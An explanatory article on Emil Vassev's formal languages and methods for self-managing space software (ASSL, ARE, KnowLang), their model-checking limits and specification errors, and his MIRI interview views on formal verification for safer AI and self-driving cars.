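# Emil Vassev on formally specifying and verifying autonomous systems

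## Vassev's career and ASSL, a language for self-managing software

Emil Vassev is a computer scientist who designs formal languages for software that manages and adapts itself. Every statement in a formal language has an exact mathematical meaning, so a computer can check a system's description before anyone builds the system. Most of Vassev's examples are space missions, where no engineer can reach the machine and a radio signal may take hours to arrive. His first language, the Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL), came out of his doctorate. He and the software engineer Mike Hinchey later developed KnowLang, a language for describing a self-adaptive system's knowledge, and Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE), a method for working out what such a system must be able to do on its own.

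In January 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. Muehlhauser began by quoting a paper on NASA swarms that Vassev had co-written, including its claim that "software developed using formal methods tends to be more reliable". He then described two cultures among AI researchers. One builds a working system first and tries to make it safe near the end. The other holds that strong safety guarantees are generally possible only if designers aim for safety from the start. It seemed to Muehlhauser that most machine learning researchers belonged to the first culture, and people who work on safety-critical systems to the second. Vassev replied that he leaned towards the second.

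Vassev came to the subject through software engineering. He took a master's degree in computer science at Concordia University in Montreal in 2005 and a doctorate there in 2008, with a thesis on ASSL. That November he moved to Dublin on an Irish state fellowship to work in Aaron Quigley's research group, as Quigley announced in *Nov 2008 Emil Vassev starts as a postdoctoral fellow* (2008). Hinchey, a former director of NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, had just become research director of Lero, the Irish software research centre. He and Vassev had already published together on NASA swarms.

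Vassev later moved to Lero's base at the University of Limerick. By the time of the interview he was leading Lero's part in ASCENS, a European research project, and Lero's joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA) on ways of developing autonomous software. *Prototyping Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems with ASSL* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2021) still lists him at Lero in Limerick, and also as an affiliate assistant professor at Concordia. According to the paper's biography of him, his collaboration with NASA inspired two NASA patents.

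### How ASSL describes a system

ASSL belongs to autonomic computing, a field that dates from 2001. That year IBM argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer and would have to manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heart without conscious effort. An autonomic system is software that manages itself under rules its designers set. In IBM's scheme, it configures, repairs, optimises and protects itself.

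Software that can act without supervision is attractive for deep-space missions, but it can also fail when no one is supervising it. In *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL*, Vassev and Hinchey (2010) cite the fault in the Ariane 5 rocket's control software as an example of an error that ordinary development methods can miss. Their solution is formal specification, in which engineers first describe the system, or what they require of it, in a language such as ASSL. Tools then check the description and generate program code from it.

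An ASSL specification has three tiers. The top tier describes the autonomic system as a whole: its objectives (such as a required level of performance), its self-management policies, its architecture, and the actions, events and measurements that the policies use. The second tier is the interaction protocol, which defines the messages and channels through which the parts communicate. The third tier describes each autonomic element, a self-managing unit comparable to a software agent, with its own policies, actions and events. In a swarm of spacecraft, the swarm is the system and each craft is an element.

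Designers need not fill in every part of this scheme, but they must include a self-management policy, because the policies determine when the system acts. A policy consists of "fluents" and "mappings". A fluent is a state that the system enters when one event occurs and leaves when another does. A mapping links the fluent to an action.

The standard example is a self-healing policy for a lost spacecraft. *Developing Model-Checking Mechanisms for ASSL*, Vassev and Hinchey's paper for the 2011 conference on Software Engineering and Formal Methods, specifies it in about ten lines. The event `spaceCraftLost` starts the fluent `inLosingSpacecraft`. A mapping connects that fluent to the action `notifyEarth`, so the swarm sends a message to Earth. Once the message has been sent, the event `earthNotified` ends the fluent. The same conditions always produce the same action, and the policy involves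 no learning or choice between alternatives.

An action can also have a GUARDS clause, which sets the condition that must hold before it may run, and an ENSURES clause, which sets the condition that must hold afterwards. If the ENSURES condition fails, the action can raise an error event, which can start another fluent. Much of an ASSL system's behaviour comes from such chains.

When a specification is complete and passes its checks, the ASSL tools turn it into a Java program. The program runs, but some of its methods are empty. ASSL describes only the self-managing layer, and programmers still have to write the code that connects this layer to a real camera or thruster.

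### Experiments with a simulated swarm

The most detailed experiments concern ANTS (Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm), a NASA concept for exploring the asteroid belt with many very small spacecraft. Up to 80 per cent of the swarm would be workers, each with a specialised instrument. Rulers would lead teams, and messengers would relay communications.

*ASSL Specification and Code Generation of Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2009) specifies self-healing for one worker and one ruler. The worker sends a heartbeat message every 60 seconds, and the ruler checks for one every 90 seconds. After a collision, the worker tests its instrument and notifies the ruler if the instrument is broken. If no heartbeat arrives, the ruler treats the worker as lost. From 293 lines of ASSL, the tools generated 8,159 lines of Java, including comments. Vassev and Hinchey ran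 this code without adding anything to it and followed its behaviour through a log of each event, each action, and the start and end of each fluent.

In the first run, nothing went wrong. The worker sent its heartbeats, the ruler received them and logged the instrument as sound, and the cycle repeated.

For the second run they added a simulated collision after 75 seconds and changed the instrument test so that it always reported a fault. The worker sent its damage report. The ruler at first logged the instrument as working, because it was still processing a heartbeat from before the collision, but started to reconfigure the team once it received the report. Meanwhile the worker's control loop kept detecting that the measured distance to the nearest object was out of range. Nobody had specified an action for that case, so the program kept printing the same warning.

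The third run tested the lost-spacecraft policy. This time the collision came at 45 seconds, before the first heartbeat, and altered guards stopped the worker from testing its instrument or sending any message. When the ruler checked for a heartbeat at 90 seconds, its action failed the ENSURES condition. The failure raised `spaceCraftLost`, which started the fluent. `notifyEarth` then ran, and `earthNotified` ended the fluent, as the policy prescribes.

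All three logs match their specifications, which is good evidence that the code generator works but much weaker evidence about a swarm. The simulated world consisted of timers and one number for distance, and the policy already covered the faults that were tested. Since some of the generated methods were empty, the log entry for a finished team reconfiguration means only that the program reached that step. Vassev and Hinchey wrote that it is far easier to demonstrate the validity of the approach than its completeness. In 2021 they listed some of the gaps. The model has no check for an instrument that still works, but badly, and none for the worker's navigation, communication or computing units. It also has no way to recover from mistakes, such as a craft that has drifted out of position.

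### Model checking and the Voyager example

Model checking automatically covers every path through a model, whereas a test run covers only one path through a program. The model is a finite set of states with transitions between them, and the model checker searches every reachable state for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the path that leads to the violation.

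The properties fall into two main classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the system never reaches a deadlock, in which every part waits for another. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A test can refute a safety property by reaching one bad state, but no finite test can refute a liveness property, because the awaited event might come after the test stops. An engineer who wants assurance about liveness therefore has to reason about everything the system could go on to do.

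The worked example for ASSL concerns Voyager 2, one of the twin probes that NASA launched in 1977 to photograph the outer planets. The Voyagers took pictures through colour filters, converted them into a stream of pixels and sent the stream to Earth by radio, and Vassev and Hinchey built a formal model of this behaviour in 2009. The model treats the spacecraft and the antennas on Earth as autonomic elements and runs to more than 1,000 lines. The property to be checked is a liveness property: whenever Voyager takes a picture, it eventually sends a message to the antennas. In temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, one can write this as

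G (picture taken → F message sent)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment".

To check such a formula, the ASSL tools have to turn the specification into a graph. Vassev and Hinchey define the graph by six components: a set of states, a set of operations, the transitions that the operations cause, an initial state, a set of elementary statements such as "the event pictureTaken occurs", and a labelling that lists which statements are true in each state. For the Voyager sample, they derive a path of seven states.

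| State | What is true in it | Operation that leads onward |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | the event `pictureTaken` occurs | Event |
| S2 | the fluent `inProcessingPicturePixels` begins | FluentIn |
| S3 | the event `pictureTaken` ends | EventOver |
| S4 | the action `processPicture` starts | ActionMap |
| S5 | the function `sendBeginSessionMsgs` starts | Function |
| S6 | the function sends message x | MsgSent |
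| S7 | no label; the path ends here | none |

They then state five correctness properties for the checker to test along the path:

1. If an event occurs, a fluent eventually begins.
2. If an event occurs, it eventually ends.
3. If a fluent begins, actions start next.
4. If an action starts, a function eventually starts.
5. If a function starts, it eventually sends a message.

Properties 1, 3, 4 and 5 form a chain from the picture to the message, with no need for Property 2. The labels on the states supply the particular event, fluent, action and function. Property 3 holds here only if "next" is read loosely. In temporal logic "next" normally means the very next state, but on this path the event ends (S3) between the start of the fluent (S2) and the start of the action (S4). Vassev and Hinchey give the five properties only in English, so they may have meant "next" loosely, but a tool would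 need a precise definition. Judging by the function that sends it, message x announces the start of a transmission, so the property does not guarantee that the picture arrives.

The same example shows why model checking becomes hard. The sample has five parts that run side by side (an event, a fluent, an action, a function and a message), and each is either idle or active. Each combination of these is a state of the whole, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, of which the path uses seven. Ten such elements working together would have 32¹⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁵. A checker that examined a million states a second would take about 36 years to go through them.

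Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. According to Vassev and Hinchey, the graph in ASSL grows at least exponentially with the number of parts that run concurrently. Real models have far more than five such parts. The small ANTS program, with one worker and one ruler, starts 17 events and 8 fluents, which alone allow 2^25 combinations, or about 34 million. Many of these can never occur, so a checker doesn't need to visit them, but each additional part can still double the total. Vassev told Muehlhauser that model checking is powerful "only when applied to finite, yet small state spaces".

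The main remedy for the state explosion problem is abstraction, which merges detailed states into coarser ones, but the problem has remained hard to solve. Vassev, Hinchey and Quigley (2009) presented their plans for a model checker in *Model Checking for Autonomic Systems Specified with ASSL* at the first NASA Formal Methods Symposium. NASA's record of the proceedings also lists a contribution titled "My 27-Year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem".

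### Which checking tools existed

Vassev and Hinchey wanted four checking tools for ASSL. The first, a consistency checker, checks a specification for errors such as mismatched types and ambiguous definitions. It also enforces built-in rules, for example that every system must have at least one self-management policy. The second was to be ASSL's own model checker, working on the graph described above. The third would translate specifications for GEAR, an existing model checker. The fourth was Java PathFinder, a program that explores the possible executions of Java code, which they planned to apply to the code that ASSL generates.

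In the 2011 report, Vassev and Hinchey described only the consistency checker as fully implemented. The model checker's engine was still in development, and they had not yet decided whether to write their own or adopt an existing one. They derived the graph in the Voyager example by analysis and simplified it for clarity, leaving out many of the possible states. The example therefore explains how a finished tool would check the property, rather than reporting that a tool had checked the Voyager specification.

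The gap matters because the consistency checker does not detect logical errors, as Vassev and Hinchey acknowledged in 2010, and so cannot establish safety or liveness properties. They say automatic code generation guarantees that a program matches its specification. But if the specification contains a deadlock, the generated program will too, and the 2011 report concedes that ASSL can generate systems with fatal errors of this kind.

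Java PathFinder might catch some of them, but according to the report it can effectively search only programs of up to about 10,000 lines. The code for one ANTS worker and one ruler already came to 8,159 lines before anyone filled in the empty methods. Partly for this reason, Vassev and Hinchey also began work on a generator that would produce a separate test for each path through a policy.

In 2007, while Vassev was still a doctoral student, he, Ormandjieva and Paquet wrote in *ASSL Specification of Reliability Self-Assessment in the AS-TRM* that one advantage of ASSL was that "it provides proof of the correctness of the behavior" of the systems it models. The first release offered consistency checking and functional testing, but neither proves that a system behaves correctly.

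Later publications report little progress on this point. In 2019 Vassev and Hinchey still described the model checker as under development, although the wording seems to date from around 2010. In their 2021 paper, they present the three ANTS runs of 2009 again, with the same line counts, and mention no finished model checker. Their next step is still to complete the generated skeleton and arrive at a first experimental prototype of ANTS.

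## From mission goals to machine knowledge: ARE and KnowLang

In ASSL, engineers write one fixed response to each fault they have foreseen. The language doesn't help them work out which faults to prepare for, and the finished system cannot choose between responses. Vassev and Hinchey's later work addresses both limitations. With ARE, engineers start from a mission's goals and look for what could threaten them. They then record the result in KnowLang, along with the knowledge the system needs to act on it.

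### How ARE works

Before design begins, requirements engineering settles what a system should do and within what limits. For systems that adapt themselves, *Autonomy Requirements Engineering* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) adds the questions of which adaptations are possible, under what constraints, and how the system carries them out. Lero developed ARE in its joint project with ESA to answer these questions.

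Engineers begin with a model of the system's goals. For each goal they record a rationale, the actors involved and the targets it concerns, and they draw diagrams that link goals to one another and to constraints in the environment. *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang* (Vassev, 2015) suggests that engineers find goals by listing the problems with the current system and negating each one. They can also ask how the system could meet a goal they already have, which leads to more detailed goals, or why anyone wants it, which leads to more general ones. At this stage they write everything in ordinary language.

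They then turn to a list of nine headings that Vassev and Hinchey call the generic autonomy requirements. The table illustrates the headings with requirements for placing the BepiColombo spacecraft in orbit around Mercury.

| Heading | Meaning | Example from BepiColombo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomicity | the self-* objectives | protect the instruments from high solar radiation |
| Knowledge | structured data for the system to reason with | the radiation each instrument can tolerate |
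| Awareness | what the system infers from its knowledge and sensors | whether Mercury's gravity has captured the craft |
| Monitoring | raw data from sensors and events | the radiation level around Mercury |
| Adaptability | the ability to change behaviour or structure | adjust the trajectory after a disturbance |
| Dynamicity | the technical ability to make a change while running | changeable communication links |
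| Robustness | coping with errors during operation | withstand a loss of communication |
| Resilience | recovering from unforeseen disruption | withstand changes in the magnetic field |
| Mobility | what moves in the system | manoeuvres to correct the orbit |

The headings are too general to use directly, so Vassev and Hinchey prepared a version for each class of space mission. The version for satellites in low polar Earth orbits includes "self-orbit", the ability to reach the target orbit and adapt to disturbances, according to Engineers Ireland's *Engineering requirements for unmanned space exploration*. BepiColombo belongs to the class of interplanetary missions with low-thrust trajectories, which use weak but efficient ion engines and the gravity of the planets they pass.

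Next, the engineers merge the list with the goals model. For each goal, they consider what in the environment could threaten it and derive self-* objectives that the system can switch to when the threat appears. They can attach a scenario to each objective, describing the conditions and the sequence of actions that would meet it. Finally, they write the objectives in a formal language. ARE covers only what the system will do. Programmers still have to implement the actions, as they did with the empty methods in ASSL's generated code.

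Vassev argues for doing this work early because a system would otherwise have to discover its alternatives while running, which he calls "complex and error-prone". He concedes that engineers cannot identify every alternative at the design stage. ARE gives them a systematic way to look for threats, but the result will still omit any threat that nobody thinks of.

### BepiColombo's orbit-placement goal

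BepiColombo is a joint mission of ESA and the Japanese space agency, JAXA. Its two orbiters, ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter (MPO) and JAXA's Mercury Magnetospheric Orbiter (MMO, now named Mio), travel to Mercury together. Vassev and Hinchey work through the goal of placing both in orbit. On approach, the pair drops the module that carried it from Earth and uses rocket engines and a low-speed capture technique to enter a polar orbit. The MPO then separates and descends to a lower orbit. The goal's actors include the engines, the base on Earth, Mercury and the Sun, and its targets are the two orbits.

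The Sun is also one of the threats. Applying the requirements for this class of mission to the orbit-placement goal, Vassev and Hinchey derive 15 self-* objectives, including variants. Some concern flying the mission, such as releasing a module at the right moment or escaping from Mercury if necessary. Four concern self-protection:

- The joined spacecraft detects high solar radiation and shades its electronics and instruments or switches them off.
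- The joined spacecraft detects high solar radiation and uses its chemical engine to move to a safer position, if possible.
- The MPO, flying alone, does the same with shades and switches.
- The MPO, flying alone, does the same with its chemical engine.

Vassev and Hinchey (2014) present this work as a proof-of-concept case study in their book *Autonomy Requirements Engineering for Space Missions*, and their accounts of it report no use in flight. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* (2026) reports that the spacecraft entered orbit on 21 November despite a software glitch that cut the engine burn short, and that the orbiters are on track to separate on 9 December.

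### What a KnowLang knowledge base contains

To act on such objectives, a spacecraft needs a description of itself and its surroundings that software can reason about. Hinchey and Vassev (2023), in *KnowLang*, define this knowledge base as a tuple, or ordered list, of three components:

Kb = ⟨Kc, Op, Ip⟩

Kc is the body of knowledge, Op is the set of operators for reading and changing it, and Ip is the set of algorithms for drawing conclusions from it. Kc includes facts, rules, constraints and one or more ontologies. An ontology is a vocabulary of concepts arranged in trees so that, for example, a tank is a kind of part and a part is a kind of entity.

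Each concept can have properties, functions and states. In the BepiColombo sample, the properties of the concept for the MMO's electric propulsion module are 200 solar cells, a gas tank, an engine and control software. Its functions are to start, stop, go forward and reverse. A state is an expression that is either true or false. For example, the module is `Operational` when its solar cells, tank, engine and software all work. Actual pieces of equipment are objects, or instances of a concept. A reference can link each concept to the program code that implements it.

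Sensor readings enter the knowledge base as metrics. The spacecraft is in the state `InHighIrradiation` when the metric `OutsideRadiation` exceeds 50. To keep reasoning fast, engineers can also define contexts, which hide details that do not matter at the moment.

A program called the KnowLang Reasoner runs on board alongside the system's other software. The system communicates with it through ASK operators, which retrieve knowledge, and TELL operators, which update that knowledge, for instance after an action or an error. The reasoner runs in a loop, re-evaluating every state on each pass to determine which goals the system has reached and which situations it is in. If a situation calls for a response, the reasoner applies a policy and can return a chain of actions for the system to carry out.

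### Policies and the radiation example

A KnowLang policy, π, is a tuple of six components:

π = ⟨g, Si, [R], N, A, map(N, A, [Z])⟩

- g is the goal, a change to a desired state, with or without a specified starting state.
- Si is the set of situations that can trigger the policy.
- R is the set of relations between those situations and the policy. A relation can carry a probability, which expresses how strongly the system believes that this policy suits that situation.
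- N is the set of conditions to check once a situation has triggered the policy.
- A is the set of actions available to the policy.
- The mapping links conditions to actions, with probabilities Z where several options share the same condition.

Square brackets mark the optional components. With these probabilities, a system can have several responses to one situation and change its preference among them.

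Vassev and Hinchey published a policy of this kind for protecting the MMO. The situation `HighIrradiation` triggers it, and the response depends on the radiation reading.

| Reading | Response | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 90 | shade the instruments and switch off electronics | none given |
| 90 or above | move the spacecraft up | 0.5 |
| 90 or above | move the spacecraft down | 0.4 |
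| 90 or above | let the reasoner generate the next actions | 0.1 |

In their other worked examples, Vassev and Hinchey have the system carry out the option with the highest probability. If these figures work the same way, the MMO would always move up at first, rather than choosing at random and moving up half the time. It would choose another option only after experience had changed the ranking.

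For the last option, the reasoner estimates where each action would lead and scores the results against the system's goals. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one, and updates its estimates from experience. It then selects the sequence with the highest total reward, so the first action may bring little benefit by itself. Hinchey and Vassev specify that the reasoner draws only on a predefined set of actions. It can still combine these engineer-supplied actions into a sequence that no engineer wrote.

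Robustness and resilience are harder to express in this form because there is no definite point at which a system has achieved them. Vassev and Hinchey treat them as soft goals, which a system meets to a sufficient degree. One example is keeping the MMO from taking protective action when radiation is relatively low. Engineers can set the required degree with probabilities or policy conditions, so a threshold such as 50 or 90 determines how cautious the spacecraft is. Vassev and Hinchey do not explain how they chose either number.

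### How outcomes change behaviour

The simplest example of learning involves the marXbot, a wheeled research robot with a gripper, a light sensor and a distance scanner. Hinchey and Vassev imagine one carrying items from point A to point B by either of two routes. Route one is shorter, so the designers give it the higher initial probability. When the robot finds route one blocked, that situation triggers another policy, which sends it back to A and then along route two. The failure lowers route one's probability, and the successful trip raises route two's.

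Hinchey and Vassev give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.7 for route one and 0.3 for route two, and each blocked trip shifts 0.15 from the blocked route to the other. After the first blocked trip they are 0.55 and 0.45, so the robot tries route one again. After the second they are 0.40 and 0.60, so on the third trip the robot takes route two from the start. It may then keep avoiding route one long after someone has cleared it. In the example, the preference changes back only if route two becomes blocked or the robot receives a message that route one is free.

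In *Modeling Self-adaptation* (2018), Vassev tests the same mechanism on a simulated self-driving car with a flat tyre near a pedestrian crossing. The policy offered several sequences of actions. The designers' first choice, with a probability of 0.5, was to prevent speeding, turn right and stop. Vassev fed the reasoner simulated conditions such as rain, snow and ice, along with feedback on the results of the actions. By the end, the reasoner's top-ranked sequence was one that had started with the lowest probability, 0.2. It contained the same three actions in a different order: turn right, stop, then prevent speeding.

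The test shows that feedback can overturn the designers' ranking. It is weak evidence that the new ranking is safer on a real road, because the testers supplied both the conditions and the feedback.

### Errors in the published specification

Vassev and Hinchey describe the BepiColombo specification as partial, so some missing definitions may exist elsewhere. But several of the definitions they published are wrong.

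The chemical engine's module is in the state `Started` if the last action it completed was `stop`, and in the state `Stopped` if the last action was `start`. The electric module defines these two states correctly. In both modules, `Reversing` is true while the module performs the action `forward`, so a module going forward counts as both forwarding and reversing, and a module in reverse counts as neither.

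The radiation policy has mismatched names. Its list of available actions includes `CoverInstruments`, but the mapping calls `ShadeInstruments`. The policy also compares a metric called `SolarRadiation` with 90, but its goal depends on `OutsideRadiation`, the only one of the two metrics that the sample defines.

The goal itself has a more serious problem. To reach it, the spacecraft must not be in high radiation, so `OutsideRadiation` must be 50 or less. It must also be in the state `AtPolarOrbit`, which is true only if the last action it completed was `moveToPolarOrbit`.

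If the two radiation metrics are the same and the reading is 70, the spacecraft shades its instruments and switches off electronics. Neither action lowers the radiation outside, so the craft still can't meet its goal, even if the instruments are now safe. If the reading is 95, the craft moves up. Even if the radiation then falls to 40, `AtPolarOrbit` is false because the last completed action was the move up. The craft could meet its goal only by performing `moveToPolarOrbit` again, and the policy could select that action only through the generated option, which starts with a probability of 0.1.

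The mistake would also affect learning, because the reasoner shifts probability away from actions that fail to achieve the policy's goal. With this goal, a move that protected the spacecraft would still count as a failure, and the reasoner would learn to avoid it. A better goal would refer to the radiation that reaches the instruments and to the craft's measured position.

The MMO may also be unable to make these moves. The self-protection objectives concern the joined spacecraft and the MPO, but the code is for the MMO. Vassev and Hinchey write that the MMO has "altitude control functions, but no orbit control functions". Since a spacecraft changes its altitude by changing its orbit, "altitude" is probably a misprint for "attitude", the direction the craft points. In that case, the MMO could not move up or down by itself.

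Another state, `ArrivedAtMercury`, is true when the craft's altitude above Mercury equals exactly 0.39, with no unit given. If one reading were 0.40 and the next 0.38, the state would stay false. The number may actually be Mercury's average distance from the Sun, which is 0.39 astronomical units.

Vassev and Hinchey's *Modeling Swarm Robotics with KnowLang* (2015), which describes marXbots rescuing victims from a radioactive area, contains a similar slip. In the text, a robot is operational when its battery is not low and it is not damaged, but in the code the second condition reads `NOT NOT` damaged, which means damaged. Since the rescue policy requires an operational robot, only damaged robots would help the victims.

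These mistakes show that a formal specification can be exact and still wrong, but not that the method is unsound, and none of them reached a spacecraft. A consistency checker could find a mismatched name, but it would accept the swapped definitions of `Started` and `Stopped` because they are legal. To detect the swap, a tool would need a separate statement of what the engineers intended, such as "after the action `start`, the module is in the state `Started`".

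### Learning after the check

KnowLang had no such tool when Hinchey and Vassev wrote their 2023 paper. As future work, they listed tools and a test bed for verifying KnowLang models. Vassev had used an early version of a test bed for the simulated car, entering the conditions through a command line.

Learning also makes verification harder. If engineers check a spacecraft's behaviour before launch using the initial probabilities, their result applies only until updated probabilities change the craft's choices. In the car test, checking the designers' first choice would not have covered the sequence the reasoner came to prefer.

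Engineers can partly avoid this problem by ignoring the probabilities and showing that every option in a policy is safe whenever its conditions hold. The result then remains valid however the ranking changes. For the two moves in the radiation policy, this means checking two actions instead of one. The generated option is much harder to check, because the reasoner can combine actions into sequences. If 20 actions were available, for example, there would be 3.2 million possible sequences of five. Hinchey and Vassev also allow the system to add or remove the situations that trigger a policy, so a complete check would have to include triggers that were not in the original specification.

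This approach does not work for guarantees about how often something goes wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that moving up fails once in 100 attempts and moving down once in 10. The craft's failure rate is 1 per cent while it prefers to move up. If it learns to prefer moving down, the rate rises to 10 per cent. A failure rate calculated before launch would need to allow for every ranking the reasoner might reach.

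Vassev suggests probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a system meets a requirement. He adds that non-determinism leads to unforeseen behaviour, which "basically, cannot be model-checked". This is slightly inaccurate, because model checkers routinely explore systems that can take any of several paths. They cannot, however, explore a path that is missing from the model. For a KnowLang system, the model would have to include the reasoner's learning as well as the policies, and neither Vassev's 2018 paper nor the 2023 paper reports such a check.

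## How formal methods could make AI safer, according to Vassev

Vassev answered Muehlhauser's first question by defining AI, which in his view depends on people's ability to transfer knowledge to software. By his definition, a machine exhibits AI when it can turn data into information relevant to its context and draw conclusions from that information.

This requires what Vassev calls artificial awareness. The machine must sense events inside and outside itself, compare the state of each component with a standard of performance, and tell normal states from abnormal ones. A spacecraft does this when it reads its radiation sensor, compares the reading with what its instruments can tolerate, and concludes that the instruments are in danger. Vassev therefore describes knowledge representation as a formal specification of the "brain" of an AI system, and a KnowLang knowledge base is one such specification.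 He adds that a machine needs an open-world model to learn, in which a statement missing from the knowledge base counts as unknown rather than false.

Vassev held this view before and after the interview. In *Knowledge representation and reasoning for intelligent software systems* (2011), he and Hinchey based intelligence on data, information, knowledge and wisdom. In *Toward Artificial Intelligence through Knowledge Representation for Awareness* (2018), they wrote that AI requires people to give computers knowledge in well-founded structures, such as rules, ontologies and logical expressions.

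Much of today's AI doesn't work this way. Training a neural network produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and engineers can't find a rule such as a speed limit by reading them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "just completely intractable to reason about". If a car uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians, Vassev's methods could cover the rules for what the car does next, but those rules would help only if the network recognised the pedestrian.

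### Designing for safety from the start

Vassev leaned towards the culture that designs for safety from the start, but he told Muehlhauser that both cultures have their niche in AI, depending on how important safety is to the system. He also said that both cultures lean towards open-world modelling with formal methods. That hardly fits Muehlhauser's description of the culture that adds safety late, whose members stress that formal methods can handle only limited systems.

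Vassev argues for starting with safety because he sees AI as "a sort of superior control mechanism". Such a mechanism can detect and respond to hazards only through the functions of the system it controls. A spacecraft's software, for example, cannot detect radiation without a sensor or respond to it without shades or switches. Designers who think about safety from the start are more likely to include such parts, which is a good reason to plan safety functions early, especially for hardware that nobody can reach after launch. But this argument alone does not justify formal methods, because engineers can fit a sensor without writing a formal specification.

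In 2009, Gerwin Klein's team completed the first machine-checked correctness proof of a general-purpose microkernel (the core of an operating system). Klein told MIRI that starting verification after everything else is finished is "too late", because engineers may then find serious problems in a design they can no longer change.

### From hazards to requirements

Vassev says safety requirements describe features and procedures that keep a system's performance predictable in normal and abnormal conditions. Engineers can take some of these requirements from safety standards, which may include fault tolerance or a limit on the probability of failure. They can derive the rest in four stages. Vassev gave no example of the stages, so the last column of the table applies them to a car whose brakes fail.

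| Stage | What engineers do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | list the conditions that may lead to an accident | the car is moving towards a pedestrian and cannot brake |
| Hazard analysis | trace the events that lead from a safe state to the accident | a brake line leaks, no sensor reports it, and the car enters a busy street |
| Identifying safety capabilities | work out what the system must be able to do to meet its goals and remain safe | detect the leak, detect pedestrians, stop without the main brakes |
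| Requirements derivation | write requirements that prevent the hazard or reduce the harm | refuse to set off with a leak; if the brakes fail on the road, stop with a backup brake |

In the last stage, requirements that reduce harm become self-* objectives, like those that protect BepiColombo's instruments from radiation. Vassev expects engineers to have already identified some of the necessary capabilities while working on other objectives.

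The stages run in one direction, but engineers often discover hazards later. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes a loop in which engineers who find a dangerous circumstance while writing the specification or the program report it to the systems engineers. The systems engineers may then add a hazard and safety requirements, and validate the requirements again. For instance, a programmer might find that the car's camera takes two seconds to restart after a fault, during which the car can't see. Vassev's four stages could include such a loop, but his description of them does not.

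### The self-driving car

Muehlhauser asked Vassev to apply his ideas to a self-driving car. Muehlhauser presumed that nobody was close to writing a formal requirement that captured the full meaning of never injuring a pedestrian. He asked which requirements engineers could formalise that would raise confidence in the car while still letting it drive normally.

Vassev's answer was to identify every critical situation in which the car is close to pedestrians, describe each as a state of the car and its environment, and specify how the car should behave in it. He gave three kinds of rule:

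- Near children or a school, the car slows to 20 mph.
- If the brakes malfunction and the car is getting close to pedestrians, it turns off its engine.
- In a snowstorm, on ice or in poor visibility, the car keeps to a low speed near pedestrians and turns on its lights and wipers.

Even the first rule needs more work before a computer can check it. Vassev defined the situation as one in which all the car's systems are operational and it is passing a school. Taken literally, this definition excludes a car with a broken wiper, so engineers would need another rule to slow that car down. They would also have to specify how close "close proximity" is and by what point the car must have reached 20 mph.

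The rule about failed brakes has a deeper problem. In temporal logic, one can write it as

G (brakes failed ∧ pedestrians near → engine off)

where ∧ means "and". A proof of this formula would show that the engine is always off in the stated conditions. What people want, however, is

G ¬(car hits pedestrian)

where ¬ means "not", and the first formula does not imply the second, because a car with its engine off keeps rolling. Its stopping distance is

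d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s, a car that coasts on a level road with an assumed deceleration of 0.15 m/s² rolls for about 265 metres and takes about a minute to stop. It would reach a pedestrian 50 metres ahead at about 18 mph. On a downhill slope of 1.5 per cent, gravity would cancel the deceleration and the car would not slow down at all. A car left in gear would stop sooner, because the engine resists the turning of the wheels, but the rule does not require that.

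Turning off the engine prevents the car from accelerating, but the car would coast to a stop within 10 metres only if it were travelling at less than 4 mph when the engine went off. The mistake belongs to the third of Vassev's stages, because the car needs the capability to stop without its main brakes. In 2017, Vassev and Hinchey repeated the rule almost word for word in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*. The flat-tyre policy that Vassev simulated for his 2018 paper is better in this respect, since its actions include stopping the car.

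A more useful requirement would relate speed to distance. The car would have to keep v² / 2a smaller than the distance to the nearest person in its path, where v is its speed and a is the deceleration its backup brake can guarantee. A full version would add the distance the car covers before the brake takes effect. Proving this requires a model of how cars move, and the result is only as good as the model. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes the same point about physical systems in general. Engineers prove that the car won't crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but they don't prove the physics itself.

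The braking deceleration a also depends on the road. If the car can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice, it needs about 40 metres to stop from 20 mph. To stop within 20 metres, it must be going no faster than 14 mph, so a car that obeyed the school rule could still be going too fast. The weather rule should prevent this, but only once engineers replace "low speed" with a number that depends on grip.

Lero describes a case study based on the same example, in which the researchers raise the safety guarantee by "modeling and testing all the critical situations" near pedestrians. In the 2018 paper, Vassev lists six such situations, including a failed traffic light and a stopped vehicle, and ends the list with "etc." But the test he reports covers only one of them, the approach to a crosswalk.

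### What formal methods add to testing

Muehlhauser also asked how much extra confidence formal methods bring. As an example of the kind of answer he wanted, he imagined a space probe that had gone through a lot of testing and had a 70 per cent chance of completing its mission. A probe that engineers had also formally verified might have a 90 per cent chance. Vassev named three gains:

1. Engineers find safety flaws earlier, before they implement the system.
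2. Better safety requirements lead to a better design and implementation.
3. Formally specified requirements help engineers to derive and generate efficient test cases.

The car's rules illustrate the first gain. If its brakes fail on a hill near pedestrians during a snowstorm, one rule makes it turn off the engine and another makes it keep to a low speed, but without brakes or engine it can't hold its speed down. A model checker could find this conflict before the rules were implemented, provided the model included what the car needs to control its speed. In an essay on AI safety engineering, MIRI (2014) quoted Hinchman and colleagues, who work on autonomous aircraft, as saying that model checking can reveal conflicting requirements "before a single line of code is written", which saves time and money compared with testing.

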